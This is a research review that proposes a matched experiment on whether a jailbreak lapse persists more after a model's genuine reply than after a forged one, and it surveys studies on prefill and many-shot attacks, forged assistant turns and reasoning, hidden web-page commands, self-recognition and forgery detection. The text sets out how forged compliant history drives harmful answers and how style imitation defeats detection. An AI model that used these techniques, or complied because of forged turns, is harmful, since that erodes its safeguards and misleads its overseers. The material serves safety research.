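| Quotation | The plain request and the reply, both inside a user message | Neutral prompt | Who appears to have written the reply |
| Harmless | A harmless request and the model's own reply | None and genuine | The effect of any earlier exchange, and the effect of its being harmful |

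The reply in the neutral-prompt history is the model's own, but it counts as transplanted because the model wrote it in answer to the jailbreak. The quotation is matched with the neutral-prompt history rather than the genuine one because both leave out the jailbreak.

It helps to have one model write both the rival answer and the paraphrase, because they then share a style foreign to the tested model. Only the paraphrase keeps the facts and the order of steps that the tested model chose, so comparing the two shows whether those choices matter without the original wording.

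If the tested model reasons before it answers, the experimenter should remove the reasoning for earlier replies from every conversation history, because a fabricated reply would have none.

### Length, detail, harmfulness and topic

The simplest way to match length is to sample many answers from the second model and pick the one closest in length to the genuine reply. Truncating the longer reply is riskier, because a reply that stops mid-sentence looks odd regardless of which model wrote it.

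Two replies of equal length can still differ in how much information they disclose. The experimenter can count the separate steps and specific facts in each, and require that the same judge give both the same harmfulness score. People who don't know which reply is fabricated should check a sample of the pairs and look for warnings and signs of reluctance.

Topic is easier to match among the harmful replies, because they all answer the same first request. The harmless reply is harder to match, but it can answer a harmless question from the same field, such as how a factory stores a dangerous chemical safely, to keep the vocabulary similar.

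Some lapses will have no good match, for instance because the second model refuses the request. The experimenter should drop these lapses from all seven conditions and report how many were dropped. If only the rival-answer condition lost its hardest requests, the conditions would no longer cover the same requests.

The experiment also needs to be fairly large. Suppose the model answers 40% of new requests after a genuine reply and 30% after one written by another model. With independent samples, an experimenter would need about 350 lapses per condition for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing histories built from the same lapse can reduce the number needed.

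### The nearest study of harmful compliance

No published study appears to make this comparison for harmful compliance by following a genuine lapse and a matched forgery with the same new request. The closest, *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026), uses only forged assistant turns.

The researchers filled the conversation history with up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful or harmless requests, then asked a new harmful question. All the answers, harmful and harmless, came from the same model, a version of gpt-oss-20B without its refusals. The researchers cut each exchange to at most 2,000 characters. They tested four models on 1,404 harmful requests, running each request twice with different exchanges, and counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance.

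With the total number of exchanges held constant, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful exchanges in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B. If these models had simply picked up a habit of answering, harmless exchanges would have raised compliance as much as harmful ones. In gpt-oss-20B, compliance stayed low whatever the mix, although the mix made a statistically detectable difference in the longer histories.

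Dai and Patel then held the number of harmful exchanges constant and added harmless ones. They fitted this equation, where H is the number of harmful exchanges and B the number of harmless ones:

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1)

The last coefficient was −0.18 for Llama and −0.20 for Gemma. If the logarithms are natural, adding 31 harmless exchanges to a history with none roughly halves the odds of compliance for both models. OLMo showed no significant effect, and gpt-oss-20B showed a very small increase.

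Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless answers reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant, which fits the character-inference account. But the extra text also lengthens the history, which alone could weaken the influence of the harmful exchanges.

A harmless history may itself affect how often the model refuses. If it makes refusal more likely, the gap between the genuine and harmless histories overstates the effect of the lapse. Comparing the harmless history with the no-history condition helps detect this.

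### Planted mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a more tightly controlled experiment on errors. The model received a list of words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the user named one or more of the words, and the model had to add their numbers to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so an answer could count as correct even if the total it started from was wrong.

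Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. An error-free history served as the control for length, and some models did worse at turn 100 even with that. Models with over 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, lost almost no accuracy with a long, error-free history, but they still became less accurate when the history contained wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

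Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than continue the text, or that the models may work out each turn afresh because the software drops their reasoning from earlier turns. The researchers found no references to earlier answers in the models' reasoning. Removing the earlier history also helped models that don't reason.

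This is good evidence that fabricated mistakes are enough to cause new ones. Each turn poses a new sum, so the new mistakes can't just be old answers repeated. But the experiment can't show whether genuine mistakes would cause more. The replies are also little more than numbers, so they have almost no style by which the model could recognize its own writing.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tests models on conversations in which the user repeats a question that the assistant has already answered wrongly. The researchers planted these wrong answers, and for multiple-choice questions they picked them at random from the incorrect options. Across six sets of questions, the accuracy of three small models fell by 10 to 42% after one planted mistake and by 24 to 62% after five.

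Nam and colleagues also tested seven small models on graduate-level science questions. After ten planted mistakes, 75 to 99% of the models' wrong answers were the planted option. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, the figure would have been about 33%. A model will therefore repeat a mistake it had no particular tendency to make. They expect a model's own mistakes to have a stronger effect, but they didn't compare the two directly.

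Repeating an answer to the same question is also closer to copying than to persistence.

### Changing who seems to have made the error

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong answer in either the user's message or the assistant's turn, and checked whether the model still reached the right one. The measure is:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

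For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of the assistant's has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%.

The two conditions use identical wording, but the error's position differs. The model continues the same turn when the error is in the assistant's turn (a prefill), but starts a new one when the error is in the user's message, and disagreeing may be easier in a new turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary role and position separately. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% even though the error was still in the assistant's turn, so much of the blind spot may have little to do with who appears to be speaking.

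Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, reduced the problem of position. They planted a false claim in a block of the model's thoughts and asked the model to check its work. In other conditions, they repeated the claim verbatim in a user message, a tool's output or a memory block in the system text before asking. On 30 arithmetic tasks, Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the thoughts. It did so 60% of the time when a user message repeated the claim and 87% when a memory block did. Repeating the claim under at least one of these other labels made a significant difference in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

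Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues ran controls on Qwen2.5 72B:

| How the claim appeared | Explicit rejections |
|---|---|
| In the thoughts only | 16.7% |
| Repeated inside plain brackets | 33.3% |
| Repeated inside tags that name no role | 40.0% |
| Repeated inside a system memory block | 70.0% |

A second copy inside the thoughts added only about seven points, which could be chance. Setting the claim apart with neutral tags added 23 points, and the memory label added another 30. The quotation condition in the matched design needs the same kind of control, because quotation marks also set a reply apart from the surrounding text. The experimenter could put the same marks around the reply in the assistant's turn.

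The labels mainly affected whether the model called the claim wrong. Final answers changed much less, because models often worked out the right value without mentioning the mistake. Chen and colleagues' opposite test is closer to a test of persistence, since it measures whether the model adopted the claim. On arithmetic tasks that Qwen2.5 72B had solved correctly, it adopted a false claim from its own thoughts about 83% of the time, and one from another role at most 3.3% of the time. Telling the model to treat the memory block as true raised the rate for that block to 70%.

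Nam and colleagues found a smaller difference on controversial opinions. Three commercial models switched away from their usual view in 28% of answers when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18% when the user held it.

In Tsui's main experiment and in Chen and colleagues', the tested model didn't make the "model's own" error, which counts as the model's only because it appears in the assistant turn. Text in that position can evidently have a special influence even when the model didn't write it.

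### Mistakes that models really make

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared artificial mistakes with natural ones. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to multiplication and Sudoku problems. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four artificial mistakes, each followed by an admission of the mistake and then the correct step. The natural mistakes came from a version of each model trained only on correct solutions.

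The trained models were much worse at spotting natural mistakes than artificial ones. Recognition fell from 94% for artificial mistakes to 8% for natural ones for Qwen2.5 on Sudoku, and from 83% to 20% for Gemma 3 on multiplication. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognised all the artificial mistakes and 78% of the natural ones, but the share it corrected fell from 99% to 40%.

The artificial mistakes weren't obviously unrealistic. For each model, at least 95% of the sibling's multiplication mistakes had an exact match among 10,000 samples from the error generator. A likelier explanation is that the generator placed mistakes at random steps, whereas a model makes them at steps it finds hard, where it is probably also worst at noticing them.

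Genuine lapses have a similar bias, because a model lapses on requests that it was already close to answering. Someone who compares them with forged answers to random requests could mistake a difference between the requests for an effect of authorship. Building all seven histories from the same lapse prevents this mistake.

Wu and colleagues' result doesn't show self-recognition. Even the natural mistakes came from a related model, and the tested models had been trained on only one of the two kinds of mistake.

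In a further test, Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to recognise many of the rest, whoever the mistakes were attributed to. Planting errors in easy sums largely avoids this problem.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing genuine and transplanted replies, although it mainly tests whether a model needs its old replies at all. The researchers took 350 real conversations and had four models answer the users' later messages, either with the full history or with a placeholder instead of each assistant reply. The full history contained the replies that the users had originally received from other chatbots in one version, and the tested model's own replies in another.

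Huang and colleagues report that, for gpt-oss-20B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the full history led to better answers than the placeholders when it contained the original replies, but worse answers when it contained the model's own.

Models might be more easily misled by their own words, but there are simpler explanations. The original replies came from leading commercial chatbots, so they may have been better. The users also wrote their next messages in response to those replies, so the model's own replies would fit the conversation less well.

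### Neutral text and missing consequences

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the content of old replies causes problems, or just their length. A judge model flagged about 14% of GPT-5.2's replies for carrying over something unwanted, such as an invented fact or code in the wrong programming language. For the three most common kinds of problem, 96 cases in all, the researchers replaced the earlier assistant replies with unrelated text of the same length. The judge found none of the problems in the model's new replies.

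That is strong evidence that content matters, though the effect is probably smaller than it appears. The researchers started from cases where a problem had occurred, and some of those problems would have disappeared by chance if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for having earlier produced "unrelated garbage text". Filler can match a reply's length and still make the conversation bizarre, so a coherent harmless reply is a better control.

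Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents, which are models that act through software tools. They froze 319 tasks after an agent had saved a wrong value, changed the history without changing the saved value, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue:

| History given to the model | Remaining items it got right |
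|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| The agent's action rewritten to show the correct value | 44% |
| Unedited, plus a neutral note from the user | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a user's note with the correct value | 66% |

Rewriting the action showed the model the correct value, so copying it would have improved the result, but the result got worse. The model may have treated the item as finished and left the wrong value in place. However, most of the loss came from other items, which Pakhomov and colleagues can't explain.

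The second experiment varied the history and the real state separately. A receipt reported that a database change had succeeded or failed, and the change was either present or missing. A success receipt reduced the share of tasks completed from 45% to 28% when the change was missing, but raised it from 38% to 49% when the change was present.

A forged lapse by an agent can have the same kind of mismatch. Suppose the forged turn reports deleting a security log that is still there. If the model then behaves differently than it does after a genuine deletion, it may be reacting to the log's presence rather than to the forgery. The experimenter can avoid this by making the reported effects real, here by deleting the log, or by using lapses that consist only of text.

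The neutral note barely changed the result on the first set of tasks, but a similar note raised Claude Sonnet 5's success by about seven points in a separate collection on the second set. Researchers therefore can't assume that a control message has no effect, and need to compare it with sending no message.

Nearly all the models in these experiments continued another model's work. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by William Guey and Pierrick Bougault as finding that this makes no difference. That study was about revising text to follow instructions, so it is weak evidence about harmful replies.

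### From errors to rule-breaking

The size of an effect on arithmetic errors is a poor guide to its size on lapses, in which a model answers a harmful request. A model that makes an arithmetic error fails at a task it was trained to do, while a lapse requires it to carry out a request it was trained to refuse. That refusal training still applies to the next harmful request after a planted lapse, and arithmetic has no comparable barrier.

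The effect on lapses can also change with the stage of training. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo 3.1 32B. After training on sample replies, harmless exchanges made the model more likely to answer harmful requests. After the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, harmless exchanges no longer had this effect. A finding about one safety-trained model may therefore not apply to the same model at an earlier stage, let alone to another company's model.

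Reasoning may protect less against lapses than against errors. A model can work out a sum correctly without looking at its old answers, but it often has good reason to consult the conversation when deciding whether to help with a request, for example to check what the user has said about their job. However, reasoning also gives the model another chance to recall its rules. The Qwen3 result can't show which effect matters more.

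The assistant label may matter less for lapses too. Chen and colleagues found very large differences between a model's own thoughts and other roles. Moving a forged harmful exchange into the user's message made little difference on average in Miao and colleagues' tests, but a large one in tests by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues. A false claim in a user's message invites the model to correct it, whereas the model can still build on a harmful answer there when it writes the next one.

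An experimenter could test how well the findings about errors apply to jailbreaks by running the matched design twice on the same model, once with harmful replies and once with wrong answers to sums. If the model's own wrong answers influenced it more than another model's did, but its own harmful replies had no more influence than another model's, the findings about errors would be a poor basis for conclusions about jailbreaks.

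## What marks text as the model's own

If the matched experiment showed that a model's own lapse lasts longer than another model's, the model must have detected some difference between the two replies. It could have used any of three cues: the role marker, which labels a passage as the assistant's; a style the model habitually uses, such as a cheerful opening followed by bullet points; or wording to which this particular model assigns a high probability.

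A forger can supply the right marker through an API and imitate the model's style. Predictability is harder to forge because it depends on the probability the model assigns to every token.

### Surprise and entropy

Surprise measures how unlikely a token was according to the model's own prediction. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before the token appears, and it equals the average surprise the model should expect:

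surprise = −ln p

entropy = sum of p × (−ln p) over all possible tokens

The surprise of a token is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gives to the token. Suppose a model's next word will be "sun" with a probability of 90%, "moon" with 5% or "star" with 5%. The surprise is 0.105 nats if the word is "sun" and 3.00 nats if it is either of the others. The entropy is the average surprise, weighted by probability, which is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 3.00 + 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.39 nats. If all three words were equally likely, the entropy would be 1.10 nats.

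When the model samples the word from these probabilities, the average surprise is also 0.39 nats. Another writer might choose "sun" half the time and each of the other words a quarter of the time. Under the model's probabilities, the average surprise of that writer's words would be 1.55 nats, so over a long reply the difference would add up to strong evidence about authorship.

A high probability under the model doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. If a writer always chose the model's most likely next word, the model would assign the result a higher probability than it assigns its own samples. The same would be true of a famous speech that the model had memorised.

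### Five models and the same 20 questions

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) used entropy to test whether models respond differently to their own text. They report that a chat model's output entropy is three to four times lower on its own text than on other text.

Some of the comparisons vary more than who wrote the text. Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages, but the web pages also differed in genre and had no chat template. In simulated conversations, entropy was lower on the assistant's turns than on the user's, but a small Qwen model wrote the user's turns, so the turns differed in both role and author.

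An experiment with answers from five models gives better evidence. The models, which had between 27 and 72 billion parameters, answered the same 20 questions, such as why earthquakes happen. Llama then processed all the answers while the researchers recorded its entropy at each token. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared in an assistant turn, in a user turn or without a template. The difference in entropy between its own answers and the other models' answers was largest in the assistant turn.

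Llama might simply have written more predictable answers than the other models. To check this, Asvin G. and Lindsey had each of the five models process the answers from all five in the assistant turn. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers had been easier to predict, the other models should have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers too.

The base version of Llama processed the same answers almost identically regardless of author. The chat version had written the Llama answers, so this doesn't show that base models fail to recognise their own writing. In a separate test, the base version of OLMo-3 32B processed its own text, and there was again essentially no difference.

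### Size and training

The entropy gap grew with model size, from near zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. Since e raised to the entropy gives the effective number of choices, a gap of 0.4 nats means the model has about 50% more effective choices per token when the text is another model's.

Asvin G. and Lindsey say the three- to fourfold difference holds across size classes, but that can't be true of the swap, in which the smallest models showed no gap. The larger figure presumably also reflects differences in role, format or genre.

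A small model is therefore poorly suited to testing for self-recognition. Even if genuine and forged lapses persisted equally in a 2-billion-parameter model, a larger model might still distinguish them. Much of the evidence on persistence comes from models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, near the lower end of this range.

OLMo-3 has public checkpoints from each stage of its training, so the researchers could see when the gap appeared:

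| Latest stage of training | Own text in the assistant turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No gap | No gap |
| Sample replies | Lower entropy than on other models' text | Higher entropy than on other models' text |
| Pairs of better and worse replies | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Slightly lower still | Lower still, with a larger change than in the assistant turn |

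After the first stage of training, the model showed the effect only with the assistant marker, but after the second, its own text was enough. An experiment that moves a reply out of the assistant turn could therefore give different results at different stages.

The effect's early appearance is surprising because the first two stages train the model on text from other sources. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest a feedback loop as one possible explanation, though they say they have no complete account. In this loop, training on assistant turns makes the model more confident in those turns, so its own replies contain fewer surprising tokens, which makes it more confident still.

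### Personas and prompts

The effect also appeared outside the ordinary assistant's voice. When Asvin G. and Lindsey told all five models to speak as a pirate, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text. The same happened when the models spoke as a scientist.

In another test, Llama wrote text under eight personas and then processed it under each of them. Entropy was lower when the two personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. If Llama wrote a lapse while role-playing, its entropy on that text would therefore be higher once the role-play instruction was gone.

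Just changing the question can make a model's own words unfamiliar to it. The researchers asked Llama to describe haggis, saved the first few words of its answer, and used them as a prefill after a vaguer request to think of a food. Across eight such pairs of prompts, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the vague request than after the specific one. The base model's entropy was lower after the vague request.

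Their explanation is that the chat model has settled on a topic before its first word, and the planted opening conflicts with that plan. When they sampled 50 answers to each vague request, the chat model did return to the same topic far more often than the base model. But the comparison also changes the request, which could itself affect entropy. A useful control would prefill the vague request with a topic the model had chosen for it.

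In the matched design, the neutral-prompt history keeps the model's reply but replaces the jailbreak with a plain request. The model would rarely have answered the plain request that way, so it may process its own reply as text from another source. If persistence falls, the experimenter can't attribute the whole drop to the missing jailbreak.

### How surprise changes confidence

To find out why a model's own text lowers its entropy, Asvin G. and Lindsey held a context fixed, added a single token and measured the entropy of the next prediction. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the most likely to quite unlikely ones, and the results roughly followed a straight line:

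(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the new token, S is that token's surprise, and H′ is the entropy afterwards. The coefficient a measures how strongly the model reacts to unexpected tokens, and β is the change in entropy when a token is exactly as surprising as expected.

In the three-word example, H is 0.39 nats. If a were 0.1 and β were zero, "moon" would raise the entropy to about 0.65 nats and "sun" would lower it to about 0.37. These two values are invented, but they show how one odd word can make a model less certain about the next word.

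The coefficient a was similar in the base model and the chat model. In the chat format, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token of ordinary surprise. Outside the chat format, β was close to zero in both models. The marker therefore seems to increase the model's confidence independently of how predictable the words are.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether surprise causes the change. They found patterns in the model's internal activity that tracked how surprising the latest token was, then pushed the activity towards those patterns. Pushing it towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and towards low surprise reduced it. Pushing it towards the patterns that tracked entropy itself had almost no effect. This is good evidence that surprise affects confidence, but they claim only that surprise explains part of the self-recognition effect.

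Sampling temperature can produce a similar difference. Even the base model's entropy fell over the course of a text when the researchers sampled at a low temperature, which favours likely words, and rose when they sampled at a high one. If a genuine lapse were sampled at a low temperature and a rival answer at a high one, the two would differ in predictability for reasons other than authorship, so an experimenter should use the same temperature for both.

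### Reports use a different mechanism

Llama can also detect whether somebody planted the start of its answer, at least when the researchers tell it that this might have happened. The evidence suggests that it does so by some process other than relying on surprising words.

Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the model's stored computation for the user's question with that for a different question. In one version, the model had freely chosen a food, and the replacement came from the request about haggis. The model then wrongly reported a prefill. They could produce this false alarm in all eight subjects.

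The opposite change suppressed correct reports. In the five subjects where the model reliably detected short prefills, it had put the probability of a prefill between 56% and 99%. After the researchers replaced the question with one that matched the planted words, that probability fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the other.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the question only when it has to give a verdict. When the researchers applied only the part of the change that lay in the surprise and entropy patterns, the verdict stayed the same. The rest of the change reproduced the full effect.

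A model that fails to report a forged turn may therefore still process it differently from its own text. Asking the model whether text was inserted and measuring entropy are separate tests, and neither result can be used to predict the other.

### Confidence and compliance

These results make it plausible that self-recognition affects whether jailbreaks persist, because a model can be less confident after a forged reply than after its own, even when both carry the same marker. But Asvin G. and Lindsey measured confidence, and a more confident model isn't necessarily more compliant.

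If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and answers it otherwise, the entropy of that choice is 0.50 nats. The entropy falls to 0.20 nats if the model refuses 95% of the time, and also if it answers 95% of the time. A drop in entropy could therefore mean either that the model has become more likely to refuse or that it has become more likely to answer.

In the swap, the researchers also averaged entropy over the reply itself, so the result doesn't show that the gap survives a new user message, where persistence begins. They used harmless questions and models that were already well behind the leading systems at the time.

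An experimenter with an open model could connect the two measurements. For each lapse, they could record the model's entropy on the genuine reply and on several equally harmful forgeries, then send the same new request after each. If persistence depends on self-recognition, it should be weaker after forgeries with higher entropy. If persistence doesn't change with entropy, the model may detect the difference without responding differently to the new request.

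Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured judgement instead of confidence by asking ten models to rate how correct or risky an action was. The action appeared either in a user's message or as the assistant's own earlier work. Models were often more lenient when it appeared as the assistant's work, mainly when they had actually produced it.

One test measured the chance that a model would rate a working code patch above a failing one when GPT-5 had written both. For GPT-5 as the rater, this was 99% when a user presented the patches and 92% when they appeared as its own previous turn. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 99% even when the same patches appeared as its previous turn. Across other pairs of models, the bias was also concentrated where the author and the rater were the same model.

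The assistant-turn marker can affect a model's ratings even when the model didn't write the text, although this effect was usually weaker. In a collection of computer-use scenarios that none of the tested models had written, moving an action into the assistant's turn changed some ratings considerably.

Simply telling the model who wrote a patch typically moved its average risk rating by less than half a point out of ten. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that scores changed with the labels and generally not with actual authorship. The tasks differed, so each result could hold in its own setting. In a persistence experiment, then, a note naming another chatbot as the author may be too weak to change how the model treats a reply.

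The results on judgement don't show how the model will respond to the next harmful request. A model that judges its own lapse less serious might be more likely to comply again. Or it might treat the lapse as weaker evidence that the assistant is permissive, and return to refusing sooner.

### Style against markers

Markers and style normally indicate the same role, so their effects are hard to separate. To separate them, Ye and colleagues placed identical passages of ordinary web text inside the markers for each role. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which markers surrounded a token. The words were the same in every role, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

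The researchers applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20B. It gave each token a probability of belonging to each role, and the average assistant score of the model's replies barely depended on the markers:

| Markers in the conversation | Assistant score of the replies |
|---|---|
| Correct markers | 96% |
| No markers | 92% |
| Everything marked as the user's | 92% |

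They repeated the test on 200 conversations with each of four open models, this time marking everything as the output of a software tool. The models' replies still had assistant scores of 85 to 98%, compared with 93 to 100% under the correct markers. User-written text was a little easier to relabel, but its user score stayed between 76 and 88%.

These scores also relate to behaviour. In the main attack, forged reasoning in a model's usual style led many models to give harmful answers, and rewording it in another style removed most of the effect. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages with different surrounding text. The command succeeded 2% of the time when its user score was lowest and 70% when it was highest. Stating in plain text that the command came from the user tended to raise the score.

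The results suggest that the model may still treat a forged reply as the assistant's after the text is moved into a user's message. The quotation history in the matched design relies on that change. If a quoted lapse persists as strongly as one in the assistant's turn, running the classifier on the quotation would help show whether the model still represents the text as the assistant's or is only imitating it.

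The classifier can't distinguish a model's own writing from that of assistants in general. Ye and colleagues tested each model on replies it had written itself, and the classifier had no category for other assistants, so another chatbot's reply might score just as highly. The swap by Asvin G. and Lindsey does distinguish one assistant from another, so the two methods complement each other.

### Markers against plain text

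Some tests of behaviour give the marker much more weight. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* compared the real role markers of Llama 3.1 8B with made-up ones inside long prompts of fabricated exchanges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the replies to 100 prompts of each kind:

| Behaviour in the examples | Inappropriate replies, real markers | Inappropriate replies, made-up markers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, first set | 44% | 1% |
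| Harmful answers, second set | 29% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, third set | 21% | 0% |
| Insults to the user | 96% | 73% |

The paper suggests that a model this small may not understand unfamiliar markers. That can't be the whole explanation, because with only four examples, insults were about as common with made-up markers (51%) as with real ones (42%). Perhaps the model could follow the dialogue with made-up markers well enough to copy its tone, but not well enough to overcome its training against harmful answers.

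Abhinav Pola found an even larger difference in an informal test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he reported in a comment on the online forum LessWrong. He placed 100 fabricated exchanges before questions from WMDP-bio, a benchmark about hazardous biology. The model declined 1.5% of the questions when he used the interface's own user and assistant roles, and all of them when he used plain-text labels for the speakers.

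This is weak evidence because it comes from one run on one old model, and the comment omits the number of questions and the refusal rate without fabricated exchanges. The change from separate turns to a single block of text may also have mattered. Pola mentions that in earlier experiments the model sometimes accused him of trying to trick it with fake compliance. So the plain-text version may have failed because it looked like a known attack, regardless of who the model thought was speaking.

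The result is compatible with the finding that style outweighs markers. Ye and colleagues note that a model can resist an attack by identifying the true source of the text or by recognising a familiar kind of attack. In the second case, the model could internally represent a fake dialogue as the assistant's words and still refuse.

The exchanges may also have had little style for the model to recognise. WMDP-bio consists of multiple-choice questions, and if the fabricated answers were little more than the chosen options, the marker was almost the only sign of who was speaking. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, tested full conversational answers. Recognisable style could also help explain why Miao and colleagues lost only about four points on average when they moved a detailed forged exchange into a user's message.

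An experimenter could test these explanations by giving one open model short and detailed forged answers, each with real markers and with plain-text labels, and recording the classifier's assistant score alongside the compliance rate. If plain-text labels lower compliance but not the score, something other than a change in the perceived speaker causes the refusals. If the score falls only for the short answers, the marker matters most when the text has no style that identifies the speaker.

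## Checking whether the model noticed the forgery

Suppose a model goes back to refusing after a forged lapse but keeps complying after a genuine one. It may have judged that the forged text wasn't its own and disregarded it, or it may have taken the text as its own and refused anyway because the content was harmful. The success rate on the next request looks the same in both cases, so an experimenter needs a separate check of whether the model noticed the forgery.

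Researchers measure detection and resistance, and a model can show either one without the other. A response shows detection if it states that somebody inserted earlier assistant text. It shows resistance if it departs from the course set by that text, with or without comment.

### Preferences with nothing to refuse

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured both on harmless questions, so that a refusal couldn't be mistaken for detection. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions about everyday choices, such as whether to play indie games or blockbuster games. The researchers asked a model each question in seven wordings and kept the ones it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

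They then inserted text on the assistant's side of the conversation in three ways. They call all three prefills, though the third is a complete forged reply:

| Kind of tampering | Inserted text | What the model wrote next |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Unfinished reasoning that leaned towards one option | The rest of the reasoning, then an answer |
| Direct answer | About the first 25 words of an answer | The rest of the answer |
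| Past turn | A complete reply that chose one option | A reply to a user asking for one final answer |

Some of the inserted text argued against the model's usual preference (opposite direction) and some argued for it (same direction). The same-direction text is a control. If a model flags only the opposite-direction text, it may be reacting to the unusual opinion rather than recognizing that it didn't write the text.

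GPT-5 judged whether the model's final choice departed from the inserted text. The researchers then asked the model whether any of its earlier content had been inserted, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They asked the same question after untouched conversations to count false positives.

In the main results, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, in a separate conversation where it was told which option to favour. The answer "not me" still counted as correct, because the text came from that other conversation.

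### What Claude Opus 4.5 noticed

These are the results for Opus 4.5 when the text opposed its preference:

| Kind of tampering | Detected | Resisted without detecting | Detected without resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 25% | 11% |
| Direct answer | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| Past turn | 9% | 28% | 4% |

The model never flagged an untouched conversation. Wang and colleagues often combine the two kinds of correct answer into one score:

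balanced accuracy = (share of inserted text flagged + share of untouched text claimed) / 2

Opus 4.5 detected 9% of altered past turns and flagged none of the untouched conversations. Averaging its accuracy on the two groups gives (9% + 100%) / 2, or 54.5%. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, although a guesser would also have flagged untouched conversations. A persistence experiment should report the two rates separately, because the average hides this difference.

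The past-turn row is the closest to a fabricated lapse. The model flagged the forgery in 9% of conversations. If it complied anyway in 4%, it both flagged the forgery and resisted in about 5%. It departed from the forged reply in 33% of conversations, including that 5%, and neither departed from it nor flagged it in the remaining 63%.

Across all the models and kinds of tampering, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. The two were related within the past-turn test, though, where Opus 4.5 resisted in roughly half of the conversations in which it flagged the forgery and in about 31% of the others.

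This doesn't show that noticing the forgery caused the resistance, because the researchers asked about tampering after the model had given its new answer. A model that has just switched from blockbusters to indie games can see that its new answer contradicts its earlier ones. When Opus 4.5 was allowed to explain its verdicts, it cited this kind of contradiction in half of its explanations for forged past turns. So the model may have detected some forgeries because it had already resisted them. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking about tampering in a copy of the conversation that stops before the new answer.

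### Style and preference

Wang and colleagues also had four other models reword the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. The rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and by 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but had no effect on detection for Gemini 3 Flash. It barely changed resistance.

Changing the direction, by contrast, affected resistance more than detection. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher, depending on the model, when the text opposed the model's preference. In the four models that detected tampering often enough to analyse, the odds of detection were only 1.7 to 3.7 times higher, and for one of them the difference could have been chance.

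Some of this contrast is built into the test, since a model has little reason to depart from text it agrees with. Better evidence comes from questions on which Opus 4.5's preference had been less consistent across the seven wordings. The model resisted more often when its preference was more consistent, while its detection rate stayed about the same.

A likely explanation is that the two measures ask the model to do different things. It can judge who wrote a passage by how the passage reads. For its final choice, it only has to give its usual answer, and a strong preference can lead it to do so without judging who wrote the passage. Similarly, a strong tendency to refuse could lead the model to refuse again after a forged lapse, without any such judgement.

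If a model detects forgeries by their style, better imitation should reduce detection. The researchers gave the model writing the forgeries five examples of the tested model's ordinary replies. For Opus 4.5, detection fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for direct answers and from 9% to 0% for past turns. Resistance also fell, but by less. An experimenter could use the same method to make forged lapses harder to notice, then check whether persistence rises.

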